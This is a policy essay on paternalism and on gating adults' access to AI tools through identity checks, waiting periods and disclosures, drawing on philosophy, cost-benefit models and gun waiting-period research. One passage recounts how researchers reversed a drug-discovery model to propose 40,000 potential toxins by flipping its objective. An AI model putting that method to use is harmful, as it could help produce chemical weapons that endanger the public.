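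Hard paternalism has serious defenders, including the philosopher Sarah Conly, whom Sunstein names in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* as one of the "coercive paternalists". They start from the evidence that people often make mistakes that damage or ruin their lives. Conly would let governments override a choice when the benefits exceed the costs. Feinberg conceded that harm is just as bad when people bring it on themselves, and that many laws most people accept seem to rest on hard paternalism, including the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to a charge of killing him. But he worried about how far hard paternalism could extend, since whiskey, cigarettes and fried food are also bad for people.

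Feinberg concluded, according to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, that sufficiently voluntary harm to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. A company that declines to serve a customer imposes no criminal penalty, so it may not need to meet so strict a standard. But even Conly's more permissive test requires showing that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The lawsuits over companion chatbots can't settle that for adults, because they don't show how many users are better off. Hard paternalism is therefore currently a poor basis for denying adults access, although better evidence could change that.

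### Restricting a company to protect its customers

Many gates restrict a company. Dworkin calls some restrictions of this kind "impure" paternalism, and his example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. He argues that the ban is still paternalistic because smokers consent to the harm, provided they have the relevant information. A rule against air pollution also restricts manufacturers to protect other people, but it isn't paternalistic, because the people who breathe the pollution never agreed to it.

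So whether a rule that restricts one group to protect another is paternalistic depends on whether the protected group consents to the risk. A law that stopped companies from offering companion chatbots to willing, well-informed adults would be impure paternalism. But a law that stops xAI from letting Grok users undress women in photographs is like the pollution rule, because the women haven't consented.

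Some writers think even Dworkin's category is too broad. Mariner (2014), in *Paternalism, Public Health, and Behavioral Economics*, argues that most public health rules aimed at industry are not paternalistic. Because people are suspicious of paternalism, calling a product-safety rule paternalistic holds its supporters to an unusually high standard of proof. She thinks this discourages governments from regulating companies and pushes them towards regulating individuals, which is the opposite of what someone who dislikes paternalism should want.

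Feinberg made a related point about food laws, which coerce food processors in order to protect buyers, most of whom want the protection. The few who might prefer a cheaper or brighter strawberry with some added risk of cancer lose that option. If the law's purpose is to give the majority what it wants, Feinberg regarded the minority's loss as a by-product and the law as an ordinary case of preventing harm to others. He added that this defence weakens if lawmakers could easily have satisfied both groups. Requiring chatbot companies to provide a safer default that adults can turn off would satisfy more people than a single compulsory setting.

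Much of this dispute depends on whether customers know what they are accepting. If a company hides evidence that its chatbot makes people dependent, its users haven't consented to that risk, and a rule protecting them is closer to the pollution case. Mill wrote that liquor sellers' interest in getting customers to drink too much was "a real evil" and justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. A chatbot company that makes more money the longer its users talk has a similar conflict of interest.

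Age checks are more complicated because they restrict the company, protect children, and make adults show identification. The checks don't protect the adults, so they aren't paternalistic towards them. Adults who object should object to the trouble and the loss of privacy.

### The insult of having someone else decide

When a gate really is paternalistic, people resent it partly because it implies that they can't run their own lives. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin built an influential account of paternalism around this. According to Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, Shiffrin thinks a person acts paternalistically when he substitutes his own judgement or action for someone else's, on a matter that is legitimately hers to control, because he regards his own as better in some respect. He doesn't have to be acting for her benefit. Shiffrin believes that this conveys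 a special insult to people who can decide for themselves.

Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), argues that paternalism is wrong in the same way that an insult is wrong. In his view, the amount of force matters much less, and a more coercive measure can be less objectionable. This is awkward for people who design mild gates, because a condescending ten-second warning might insult an experienced nurse more than a two-day identity check required of everyone.

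Fox replies that the insult is nothing special, because failing to respect someone as a person capable of making decisions is only one of many ways people fail to respect each other. He also thinks that an action is paternalistic only if it comes from care for the person it affects. That care softens the insult and gives the paternalist a partial excuse if he turns out to be wrong. Fox imagines a man whose brother is trying to give up smoking, and who secretly buys up all the local supplies of his brother's favourite brand of cigarettes. The brother might be annoyed to find out, but he would have more reason to be annoyed if a stranger had done it to win a bet.

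A company can use this excuse only if it cares about its users. If it restricts them mainly because it fears lawsuits, Fox's account doesn't excuse the restriction, which would be disrespectful but not what he calls paternalism.

Shiffrin's definition helps to explain why the charge of paternalism has less force against gates that protect third parties. A provider that won't let a security researcher attack a hospital's live network substitutes its judgement for hers, but the hospital's safety isn't hers to decide. She would have good reason to feel patronised if the provider wouldn't let her risk her own laptop.

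An applicant might also feel insulted if a provider asks for her passport, because the request suggests that she could be a criminal. That complaint is about suspicion rather than paternalism, and asking every applicant for the same document makes the request much less insulting. Even a real insult doesn't rule out a policy. Cornell counts paternalism against a policy but accepts that the policy can still be justified. Most people would probably accept being talked down to occasionally if it prevented a few suicides.

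### The slide towards heavier rules

Another objection is that a gate, even if harmless today, may lead to heavier restrictions later. Rizzo and Whitman argue in *Little Brother Is Watching You* (2009) that "new paternalist" policies are especially likely to grow in this way. These policies aim to help people make better choices by their own standards while interfering only slightly. One variety, "asymmetric paternalism", is supposed to greatly help people who make mistakes while burdening careful people little or not at all.

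They use "soft" and "hard" to describe how intrusive a policy is. Automatic enrolment in a savings plan is soft, a ban on trans fats is hard, and cooling-off periods are somewhere in between. Feinberg's distinction depends instead on whether the person made an informed choice, so even a mild measure is hard if it overrides one.

The slide happens because each step is small. A wait of one day is much like a wait of two, so someone who has accepted the first will struggle to explain what is wrong with the second. Vague terms have the same effect where there is nothing to measure. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a butter knife is similar to a steak knife, a steak knife to a dagger, a dagger to a sword, and a sword perhaps to a gun. "High-risk capability" is at least as vague as "weapon". A provider that gates the writing of exploits might next gate the confirmation of flaws, then network scanning,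 and eventually much ordinary debugging.

Accepting the good rule now and rejecting the bad one later may not work, because different people may make the later decision, and some of them may have something to gain. A firm that sells identity checks would profit from every extension of the rules. Rizzo and Whitman add that officials have biases of their own, which makes the slide from the good rule to the bad one even more likely.

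People who make the slippery-slope argument don't claim that a severe policy is inevitable, only that accepting a mild one makes it more likely. It is hard to know how much more likely. The pause in AB 1988 grew from 20 minutes to an open-ended wait, which is the sort of change they have in mind, but the bill then stalled.

The objection is a better reason to draw firm lines than to have no gates. A provider can name the specific tasks it restricts instead of using a general word like "dangerous". A soft paternalist gate is also limited because it always lets an informed adult through in the end. Removing that guarantee would clearly change the kind of policy, whereas hardly anyone would notice a third day added to a two-day wait.

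### Companies as moral guardians

Most AI gates are set by companies, which are unelected and can change the rules overnight. The MIT philosopher Kevin Mills discusses this power in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (2024). He accepts that developers are sometimes morally obliged to have "guardrails", meaning restrictions that stop people from misusing a technology, but he thinks an unlimited authority to impose them is incompatible with respect for users' freedom. He allows them only to prevent accidental misuse and to prevent people from violating other people's rights, as long as the means are proportionate. He accepts that some people will then use AI in ways that others dislike, and regards this as a drawback of liberty.

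The Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT*, an account of a talk he gave at an American school in 2023, mentions two requests that ChatGPT refused at the time. One was for help making an explosive device, and the other was for a story in which the covid vaccine causes serious health problems. By his test, the first refusal is easy to defend because bombs kill people who have a right not to be killed. The second is much harder to defend because a short story doesn't violate anyone's rights just because its premise is false, although someone who passed it off as news might do real damage.

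Most of today's disputed gates can be sorted the same way. A check on people who want to write exploits aims to prevent rights violations, so the remaining question is whether it is proportionate. A block on sexualised pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them also passes. A warning that a chatbot's medical advice may be wrong prevents accidental misuse, much like the shout to the man on the bridge. But if a company bars informed adults from romantic conversations with a chatbot because its executives find them unhealthy, neither purpose covers the ban.

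Companies can reply that a bookseller doesn't have to stock every book, and that a customer who dislikes one AI provider can go to another. This is a reasonable answer when there are several good alternatives. It is weaker for the most capable models, because only a few companies make them. It is weaker still if those companies all adopt the same restrictions, because someone whose profession depends on such a model then can't get around a refusal by switching providers.

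His two purposes leave some hard cases open. An attack on a hospital clearly violates the patients' rights, but it is less clear whether a hobbyist violates his neighbours' rights by running an experiment with a one in a million chance of infecting them. If every small risk counts as a violation, the limit would permit almost any guardrail, but it would permit too few if only harm that is certain counts. A developer has to settle most of these cases by judging what is "proportionate", and needs some way to do that.

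### When protecting others is a pretext

A gate that protects other people escapes the charge of paternalism, so sponsors have an incentive to argue that their gate protects others. For example, some defenders of American motorcycle helmet laws argued in court that a stone might hit a bareheaded rider in the face, causing him to lose control and injure somebody else. Feinberg found no sign that this happened often enough to matter. The laws were plainly meant to protect the rider's own head, and Feinberg quoted a judge who pointed out in 1968 that if lawmakers had been worried about stones, they could have required a windshield.

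The judge's test works for AI gates too. If the sponsor of a gate says it protects third parties, one can ask what the gate would look like if that were its only purpose. Suppose a state makes adults wait a week before using a companion chatbot, on the ground that chatbots sometimes encourage violence against relatives. A lawmaker worried mainly about the relatives would more likely want the company to respond when users make threats. A week's delay for everyone, including people who live alone, looks like an attempt to protect the users.

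A more general version of the argument is that all self-harm burdens other people. Injured motorcyclists use ambulances and hospital beds that taxpayers fund, and a person who withdraws into conversations with a chatbot may leave his family to do the housework. Feinberg accepted that such burdens exist. But if any burden on others were enough to justify a restriction, no restriction would ever count as paternalistic and the harm principle would protect nobody.

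Feinberg allowed for exceptions when the numbers become large. In a fort under siege, a man who stops fighting endangers everyone else, and Feinberg thought a society could approach the same point if enough of its members withdrew. Ten thousand self-supporting people who spend their days smoking opium may be nobody else's business, but it would be other people's business if half the population did the same. Someone might eventually make a similar case about chatbots. They would need more than a few worrying stories to show how many people had withdrawn and how that affected everyone else.

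### What innocent requesters can object to

If a gate is really meant to protect third parties, the charge of paternalism fails, but honest requesters still have a complaint. They have done nothing wrong, yet they have to wait, hand over their documents and perhaps lose access because of what somebody else might do.

Mill took complaints like this seriously. He thought governments were far more likely to abuse their power to prevent crimes than their power to punish them, because almost anything people are free to do could make some crime easier. He also opposed limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, partly because it would inconvenience everybody just because some people would drink too much. But he accepted laws that reserved the trade for respectable sellers and closed houses where criminals met to plan their offences.

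A provider can give an honest requester who objects three good answers. She is also a member of the public, so the gate protects her medical records, like everyone else's, from attackers. She can't expect the provider to know she is honest before it has checked. And if every applicant goes through the same short procedure, nobody has singled her out.

These answers become less convincing as the burden grows or falls more unevenly. An independent researcher, for instance, can't join the higher tier of Anthropic's programme, though she may be more careful than many of the people who get in through their employers. The rule may still be sensible, since an organisation is easier to trace and has more to lose, but it excludes her because of a generalisation about individuals that may not be true of her. She can reasonably ask for evidence that the rule prevents serious harm and that nothing less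 burdensome would prevent it.

### When the burden is proportionate

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way of making that comparison. They suggest estimating how much harm a restriction prevents for each unit of legitimate value that it destroys, and they break the estimate into two parts. The value ratio compares all the harm from misuse with all the benefit from legitimate use before anyone restricts anything. The targetedness ratio describes how much more the restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. It depends on how often the restriction catches each of them and on how much difference it makes when it does. Multiplying the two ratios gives the result. (Their prose at one point has the targetedness ratio upside down, but their equation puts misuse on top, as the argument requires.)

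In a hypothetical example, 10,000 honest people and 10 attackers apply for a cyber tool. The tool is worth $1,000 to each honest person, and each attacker would use it to do $500,000 of damage. The possible damage is $5 million and the possible benefit is $10 million, so the value ratio is 0.5. Suppose the identity check stops 80% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest people, which makes it 40 times as likely to stop an attacker as to refuse an honest person. The attackers it stops can still do half their damage with other tools, while the honest people it refuses lose the full $1,000, so the targetedness ratio falls from 40 to 20. The gate prevents $2 million of damage and costs the 200 honest people it refuses $200,000, a ratio of 10, which is the value ratio multiplied by the targetedness ratio.

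That calculation leaves out the honest people who pass. If the wait and the paperwork cost each of the other 9,800 only $100, that adds $980,000, and the ratio drops from 10 to about 1.7. In this example, most of the burden falls on people the gate eventually lets through. A provider that counts only its mistaken refusals could badly underestimate the gate's cost.

The result also depends heavily on what the attackers can get elsewhere. If refused attackers can still do 95% of their damage with a free open-weight model, the gate prevents only $200,000 of damage. Its costs are almost six times that, so it is no longer worth having. A check that is justified one year could therefore stop being justified the next as open-weight models improve.

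In practice, designers rarely have figures like these. Providers can count refusals and appeals, but nobody knows how many attackers a gate has deterred. For biology tools, the estimate depends mostly on the chance of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Designers can still apply Anderljung and Hazell's three conditions for restricting a capability, which don't require precise numbers. Some or all of the conditions should hold, but none has a set threshold.

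One condition for restricting access is that later measures wouldn't be enough. Nuclear weapons are so hard to defend against that governments try to limit who has them. Toxins are similar, because an attacker could strike almost anywhere and punishing him wouldn't undo the deaths. Spam is different, since filters catch most of it and the messages that get through do little damage.

Another justification is that the harm is large enough. It may be large compared with the benefit, as with DeepNude, an app made to remove women's clothes in photographs. Vetting users would be pointless for a tool like that because hardly any of them would be legitimate, so the sensible course is not to offer it. Or the harm may be large in absolute terms even though the benefits are larger. Drug-discovery models probably do much more good than harm, but the harm they could do is so severe that Anderljung and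 Hazell think a careful restriction is worth the burden.

The last condition is that the restriction can be well targeted. They especially favour measures that hardly affect legitimate use and make misuse easier to trace, such as invisible marks that link an image to the user who made it. These marks are a modern form of Mill's register. Like the register, the marks barely inconvenience honest people, so they don't have to prevent much harm to be worthwhile, but they rely on somebody acting on the evidence afterwards.

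Biology tools that can design toxins come closest to meeting all three conditions. Anderljung and Hazell would put a drug-discovery model behind an online service that withholds highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for researchers who have a good reason to see them. Most chemists would never encounter the gate, but determined people could get around it. The researchers who produced the list of 40,000 potential toxins used public data and software. They reversed the model's preference for safe molecules by swapping a 1 and a 0, then ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who could do this is still worthwhile. That seems right if legitimate researchers wait a few days for approval, but less clear if they wait months. They also think checks on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more than anything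 done to the model.

Spear phishing, where a fraudster sends a message written to deceive one particular person, is a poor candidate for a gate. The message may look just like an ordinary business email, so a model has little chance of telling them apart. A gate on writing emails would burden almost everybody who uses AI at work to hinder a small number of fraudsters, who could easily write the messages some other way. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers instead log suspicious requests and investigate or restrict the users who keep making them. As with Mill's violent drunk, this restricts people because of what they have done, and other users can still write emails freely.

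## Deciding whether a waiting period would prevent harm

Unlike an identity check, which prevents harm by turning some people away, a waiting period gives the tool to anyone who still wants it when the wait ends. It therefore prevents harm only if some people drop a harmful plan in the meantime, and it delays everyone else too.

### The test for asymmetric paternalism

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, offered a way to weigh the few people a policy helps against the many it inconveniences. They were defending asymmetric paternalism, which is meant to cost careful people little or nothing. A policy passes their test if

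pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who would otherwise make the mistake, B is the policy's benefit to each of them, and C is its cost to each person who would have chosen well anyway. I is the cost of running the policy, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

When mistakes are rare, even a small cost to the people who wouldn't make them can outweigh the benefit of preventing them. If one person in a hundred would make a mistake and avoiding it is worth $500 to him, a policy that prevents it does more harm than good once it costs each of the other 99 more than about $5.

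Their model of a cooling-off period shows where B and C come from. Suppose a man gets excited about a motorbike in a showroom. The bike is worth μ to him after subtracting the price, but in his excitement he overvalues it by ε. If μ is −$500 and ε is $800, buying looks $300 better than keeping the money, so he buys the bike and ends up $500 worse off. If he has to wait until the excitement fades, ε disappears and he keeps his money. But the delay lowers the value of buying from μ to μ′, because buyers have to come back another day and do without the bike until then. A careful buyer for whom μ is $600 and μ′ is $580 still buys it, but is $20 worse off for having waited.

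Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, argues that waiting periods are not asymmetrically paternalistic, because they delay everyone who wants to act, including people who have already thought hard about it. Waiting periods do delay everyone, but the test allows some burden on careful people, so whether a particular wait passes depends on how large that burden is. A day's delay hardly matters to someone buying a motorbike they will keep for ten years, but it could matter very much to someone whose network is under attack.

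### Adding the harm to other people

The test counts the people making the decision, the firms and the cost of running the policy. It leaves out anybody else who might be hurt. That is reasonable for savings plans and impulse purchases, but most AI gates exist to protect other people. One can extend the test by adding qH, where q is the share of requesters who give up an act that would have hurt someone else, and H is the harm each of those acts would have done. The extra term is not part of Camerer and colleagues' paper. With it, the condition becomes

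pB + qH − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

In an invented example, 10,000 people ask for an AI tool and the provider makes them all wait two days. The wait costs each of them $20, or $200,000 altogether, and costs the provider nothing. Because of it, 30 people give up a harmful act. If each of the 30 is $1,000 better off for not having done it, the wait produces $30,000 of benefit and clearly fails. But if each act would also have done $10,000 of harm to someone else, the total benefit is $330,000 and the wait passes. (The example charges the $20 to everyone, including the 30. The formula gives the same answer if B is what each of them gains after paying for the wait.)

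Now suppose half of the 30 find an ungated tool and commit the same act with it. The wait then prevents only 15 acts, worth $165,000, and again costs more than it saves. It has to prevent at least 19 to pay for itself.

Like an identity check, a waiting period does better when the substitute is weaker. If the ungated tool does only 60% as much damage, the total rises to $231,000 and the waiting period passes.

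A provider could probably make a decent guess at how much the wait burdens its users, but it would have much more trouble estimating the figure of 30. It can count the people who never come back, but it usually can't tell why. If 500 of the 10,000 disappear, most of them could be students whose deadline passed, though the provider may be tempted to announce that it has stopped 500 risky uses.

A waiting period may also fail when the harm falls on somebody else. In the motorbike case, the buyer is making a mistake, and time corrects it. A fraudster who expects to make $5,000 may be right about what the fraud is worth to him. A delay stops him only if it makes the fraud more trouble than it's worth.

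A waiting period can deter petty wrongdoing simply by being inconvenient. A boy might make a cruel fake recording of his teacher if it took ten seconds, but not bother if he had to come back another day. A provider that relies on this inconvenience should also expect to lose some honest users whose reasons for wanting the tool are not very strong.

### Gun waiting periods and suicide

Most of the evidence on whether waiting periods prevent harm comes from American gun laws. Some states make buyers wait between buying a gun and taking it home. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that these waits last 3 to 14 days, depending on the state.

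Suicide fits the theory best because many suicidal crises pass and guns are unusually deadly. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, about 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with 56% for drowning and 53% for hanging. Someone who can't get a gun and tries another way is therefore much more likely to survive.

Researchers can't assign gun laws to states at random, so they mostly compare outcomes in states that changed their laws with outcomes in states that did not. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin did this in 2017 for every change to waiting-period laws in the 45 years starting in 1970. They found fewer suicides under waiting periods, but the effect's size and statistical significance varied with the model they used.

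Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied gun purchase delays from 1990 to 2013. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* reports that they linked the delays to substantially fewer gun suicides, with no corresponding rise in suicides by other means. Arnold and Priestley (2025) used county records from 1991 to 2019 and controlled for other gun laws. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary from a social-science data archive.

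*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate. It uses county death records from 1959 to 2019 to compare ten states that adopted a waiting period with 13 that never had one. Adoption reduced gun suicides by 0.92 per 100,000 people, or 12%. In a separate comparison, gun suicides rose by 4.5% in eight states that repealed their waiting periods.

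The 12% figure is probably too high. States often pass several gun laws at once, and Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the waiting period from that of the other laws. They also found that suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% after repeal, far more than gun suicides did. Making guns quicker to buy should not cause more hangings, so something else was probably raising suicides in those states.

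Their figures for particular groups are even less reliable. The 40% fall among people over 55 is not statistically significant. The 37% fall among white people implies that about 39 in 100,000 of them had been dying by gun suicide each year, while the overall estimate implies about 8 in 100,000 for everyone. Those rates are hard to reconcile because most of the population was white.

At the low end, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 2% from the fifth year onwards, with a 95% range from a 9% fall to a 6% rise and a 71% probability of any reduction. Overall, the evidence makes a modest reduction likely, perhaps between 2% and 7%.

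Even a modest reduction in risk can justify a good deal of waiting when the harm is death. Hadah and colleagues calculate that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year, worth $41 billion at $13.7 million per life. That is roughly what their estimate gives for the entire US population, so it is better understood as the effect of a wait in every state. If 20 million people a year then had to wait, the benefit would exceed the cost unless waiting cost each of them more than about $2,000. If waiting periods actually reduce deaths by 2%, the limit falls to about $340, which is still high for a delay of a few days.

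### The disagreement over homicide

The homicide results are more relevant to most AI gates, because the person who waits is a danger to someone else. These results are also much less consistent.

Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%. They got the same figure from a natural experiment involving the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994 and gave local police chiefs up to five business days to check each handgun buyer. States with approved checks of their own were exempt, so the researchers could compare states where the law imposed a wait with states where it did not.

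According to UAB, Edwards and colleagues found the opposite, that waiting periods do not prevent homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates a 1% reduction in gun homicides, with a 95% range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes a fall as large as 17%. It puts the probability of any reduction at 53%.

Reviewers who consider the studies together are more favourable to waiting periods. The research organisation RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies for the final scheduled edition of its review of gun policy. RAND's researchers say there is moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce both firearm suicide and total homicide, according to *Amid shifting legal and political landscapes*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funds the project. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, lists the same finding among those it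 objects to in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*.

So it is reasonable to think that gun waits prevent some killings, but a designer should not count on anything like 17%. Suicide and homicide may also differ for the reason the motorbike model suggests. A person who wants to die during a crisis may well no longer want to a week later. Some killers act in a rage that would have passed, but others have a lasting grievance or expect to gain something, and can wait.

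The Brady Act also complicates the distinction between a vetting delay and a cooling-off period. Congress created a vetting delay to give police time to check the buyer, but it also gave an angry buyer up to five business days to calm down. Researchers can't easily tell from the natural experiment whether any lives saved were due to the check or the wait. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement that local police chiefs carry out the checks, and Hadah and colleagues report that most of the affected states in their comparison group soon stopped enforcing the wait. The case was about whom Congress could order to do the checks, so it did not settle whether a government may make every buyer wait.

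An AI provider that speeds up its identity check might lose a similar side benefit. If the provider thinks the old delay prevented impulsive misuse, it should check whether the delay passes the test as a cooling-off period, apart from the identity check.

### What carries over to AI

The gun evidence is mostly about people who decide during a brief crisis to get a deadly weapon and would use it soon afterwards. Few AI harms happen this way. A gang that extorts money from hospitals has to find a way into the network, copy the records and negotiate a payment, which can take weeks. Anyone trying to make a dangerous pathogen faces months of laboratory work. A two-day wait at the start would make almost no difference to either.

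A waiting period may still prevent harm in some cases. An employee who loses his job in the afternoon might want to wreck the company's systems that night, while his passwords still work. If he has to wait a day for an AI tool that could help him, he may calm down, and the company will probably have cancelled his passwords by then.

Impulse probably matters most in the imitation of real people, because it takes so little effort. Even so, a delay is often the wrong response. A provider that recognises a request for a fake nude of a real woman should refuse it, since a delay would only postpone the harm. A delay makes more sense for something like voice cloning, which has many honest uses. A man who is furious after a break-up might want to fake a recording of his ex-girlfriend but be ashamed of the idea a few days later, and an audiobook narrator who wants to clone her own voice can usually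 wait that long.

A waiting period can also end long before someone decides to cause harm. Waiting periods for guns mainly affect new purchases, as RAND's researchers point out, so they do nothing to delay someone who already owns a gun. A waiting period for an AI subscription has the same weakness. If a man signs up in January to practise his Spanish and decides in June to harass his ex-wife, his waiting period will have ended months earlier.

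Unlike a gun shop, an AI provider still controls the product after the sale. It could let people sign up immediately and impose the wait later, for example the first time a user tries to clone a new voice. This would catch more impulsive acts, but repeated waits cost more. In the invented example, where each wait costs a user $20, the total is $200,000 if users wait once and $2.4 million if they wait every month for a year. Waits during use therefore have to be very short, or limited to things most people rarely do.

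Substitutes are likely to be a bigger problem for AI than for guns. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. People who lived closer could drive across the border. An AI user can switch to another provider without leaving the browser, and may be able to download an open-weight model for free. A company that imposes a wait should expect many of the people it is worried about to go elsewhere, unless other providers impose one too or its model can do something theirs can't.

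The gun evidence applies only partly to companion chatbots, though they may seem the closest parallel because the user is the one in danger and the crisis may pass. A waiting period for guns keeps a deadly object away from someone in a crisis, while a chatbot pause takes away a conversation that may be making things worse or may be keeping the user going that night. The gun studies support the idea that many crises pass, but they don't show whether pausing the conversation is the best way to get someone through one.

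### Whether anyone can know the right length

Someone also has to decide how long the wait should last. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that policymakers don't know enough to do this well. They accept that people in a "hot" state, such as anger or sexual arousal, sometimes make choices they wouldn't make when calm, but they object that a regulator would have to find out much more than that.

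The regulator would first need to know which choice reflects what the person really wants, and that may not be the one that seems calm. Someone who gives in to a temptation and regrets it the next morning may be feeling guilty, and guilt is a heated emotional state too. Years later he may be glad he gave in. Rizzo and Whitman think economic theory offers no way to decide between these points of view, so regulators will tend to fall back on their own preferences.

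A cooling-off period should last about as long as it takes for the feeling behind a decision to fade, since any further delay burdens people without helping them. But the right length varies with the person, how strong the feeling is and what set it off. Setting a single rule for everyone would require knowing how common each situation is, which has been described as "knowledge no one has". The rule should also allow for people's own precautions, since someone who always sleeps on a big decision needs a shorter required wait, or none.

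Some feelings don't fade while the decision is still ahead. A person who is frightened by having to think about a serious illness may be just as frightened a week later, because he still has to make the choice. Rizzo and Whitman say that a delay has no apparent benefit in such cases. Loneliness may be similar. If a man wants a companion chatbot because he has nobody to talk to, he will probably want it just as much after a three-day wait.

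This objection is much weaker when the gate protects someone other than the user. A provider doesn't need to know whether the man who wants to clone his ex-girlfriend's voice is expressing his true preferences, because she is entitled to protection either way. The provider still needs to know how long he is likely to stay angry and how much the delay burdens everyone else.

The gun research gives only a rough idea of how long a waiting period should be. Hadah and colleagues found that each extra day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides, which suggests that longer is better. *Trends and Disparities*, however, reports that waits of two to seven days were the most effective at reducing gun deaths. On that evidence, there is little reason to choose two weeks over one. We can learn little from either result about how long a person stays angry enough to misuse an AI tool.

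But a wait can be the wrong length and still be better than no wait. In the invented example, the two-day wait has a net benefit of $130,000 when nobody finds a substitute. If one day would have prevented the same 30 acts, the second day wastes $100,000 of users' time, but the policy's benefits still exceed its costs. Rizzo and Whitman could fairly reply that a regulator who doesn't know the numbers can't assume that they do. Their argument therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the wait, but doesn't rule out meeting it.

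AI providers are in a better position than lawmakers to test whether a waiting period prevents harm. A provider could randomly assign new requesters to wait an hour, a day or three days, and then compare how many in each group it later catches misusing the tool. This would be reckless for biology tools, where one mistake could be a disaster, but reasonable for less dangerous tools.

To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 30 harmful acts per 10,000 users to 15, however, the provider would need roughly 16,000 users in each group. The comparison would also miss any misuse the provider failed to notice, including misuse by people who got tired of waiting and switched to another company's tool.

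### Whether a wait replaces harsher rules

People sometimes defend waiting periods as a compromise. A company nervous about a capability might offer it with a two-day wait instead of withholding it, which would give users more freedom. Grossmann tested whether people who make rules for others think this way.

About 2,700 American adults set rules for someone playing a risky game. The player faced 25 boxes, each worth $20, and could open as many as he liked, but one box contained a "curveball" that wiped out all his winnings. The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes he opened. One group knew that he would decide immediately, a second that he would have a day to think, and a third that he could change his mind the next day. A fourth group could set a cap and also choose whether to make him wait a day.

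The rule-makers expected thinking time to help. On average, they predicted that a player who decided at once would open about 12 boxes and that one who waited would open about 11, closer to the nine or ten they thought sensible. Yet they set almost the same cap whether or not the player had to wait, at between 17 and 18 boxes. Of those who could impose a wait, 39% did, and they set caps no higher than those who didn't. Having the option to impose a wait increased the share of people who restricted the player in some way from 68% to 78%.

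Grossmann suggests that people think the two rules serve different purposes. A wait may calm an ordinary player who is a bit too eager, while a cap stops the occasional player who would open 24 boxes. That is a sensible reason to use both, and it might also justify an AI provider combining a wait with a usage limit.

The experiment also offers some support for Rizzo and Whitman's worry that rule-makers substitute their own preferences for other people's. A player would maximise his average winnings by opening 12 or 13 boxes. The rule-makers expected players to open slightly fewer, yet generally thought they were taking too much risk. They were judging players by their own caution, which was greater than the game required, rather than correcting a mistake in arithmetic.

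The rule-makers were ordinary members of the public, and players could win at most $480, so company executives and legislators deciding about dangerous tools might behave differently. The experiment also measured only what the rule-makers expected and did, not whether waiting improved anyone's choices. Still, the result is a reason to be sceptical when someone proposes a waiting period as the gentle alternative to a ban or a strict limit. Users who accept the wait as a substitute should ask the company to commit to dropping the harsher rule at the same time.

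## Deciding what requesters must be told

A waiting period gives people time to think but no new information. Providers and lawmakers often choose mandatory disclosures instead, because a warning is easy to display and annoys people less than a two-day delay. Whether a disclosure prevents any harm depends on its purpose and who reads it.

### Four jobs for information

Some information helps a person decide whether to accept a risk to herself. An adult who reads that some people have become dependent on companion chatbots gets nearly all the benefit of that information, since she may decide not to sign up, or may sign up and track how many hours she uses one.

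Other information prevents accidents. A security tester may not realise that her AI agent can reach computers outside the test. If the provider tells her, she can disconnect the agent from the internet, which makes the owners of those computers safer even though they never saw the notice.

Teaching someone a skill takes longer than telling them a fact. A tester may know that an AI agent could get out of her test network and still not know how to build a network that would contain it. She needs instruction and practice, and somebody has to check that she can do it.

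Telling requesters something can also make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know it. If a provider has shown the tester a list of the addresses her client owns, and has a record that she saw it, she can't easily claim that she attacked another company's server by mistake. Such records are more useful for facts than for legal rules, since courts rarely accept ignorance of the law as a defence.

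Third parties benefit most from accident prevention and training, provided the requester wants to avoid hurting them. Warning requesters so that they can't later claim ignorance helps third parties only if somebody catches the offender and uses the record of the warning. Telling a requester about the risks to herself doesn't help third parties, however well she understands those risks.

A warning won't stop a person who intends harm because, like Mill's poisoner, he already knows the danger. Telling him he could go to prison may work better, but only if he expects to get caught.

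A detailed warning can help a requester who has bad intentions. If the safety notice for a biology tool lists the changes that would make a virus spread more easily, he learns what to ask for. The provider should describe the precautions in such a notice and leave out the details of the danger.

### Whether disclosures change anything

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarises a book that the legal scholar Ben-Shahar wrote with Carl Schneider. The book opens by suggesting that mandated disclosure is both the most common and the least successful form of regulation American lawmakers use. Ben-Shahar and Schneider identify two problems with it. Overload occurs when a single disclosure contains more than people can absorb. Accumulation occurs when people face too many disclosures to attend to them all, even if each is excellent.

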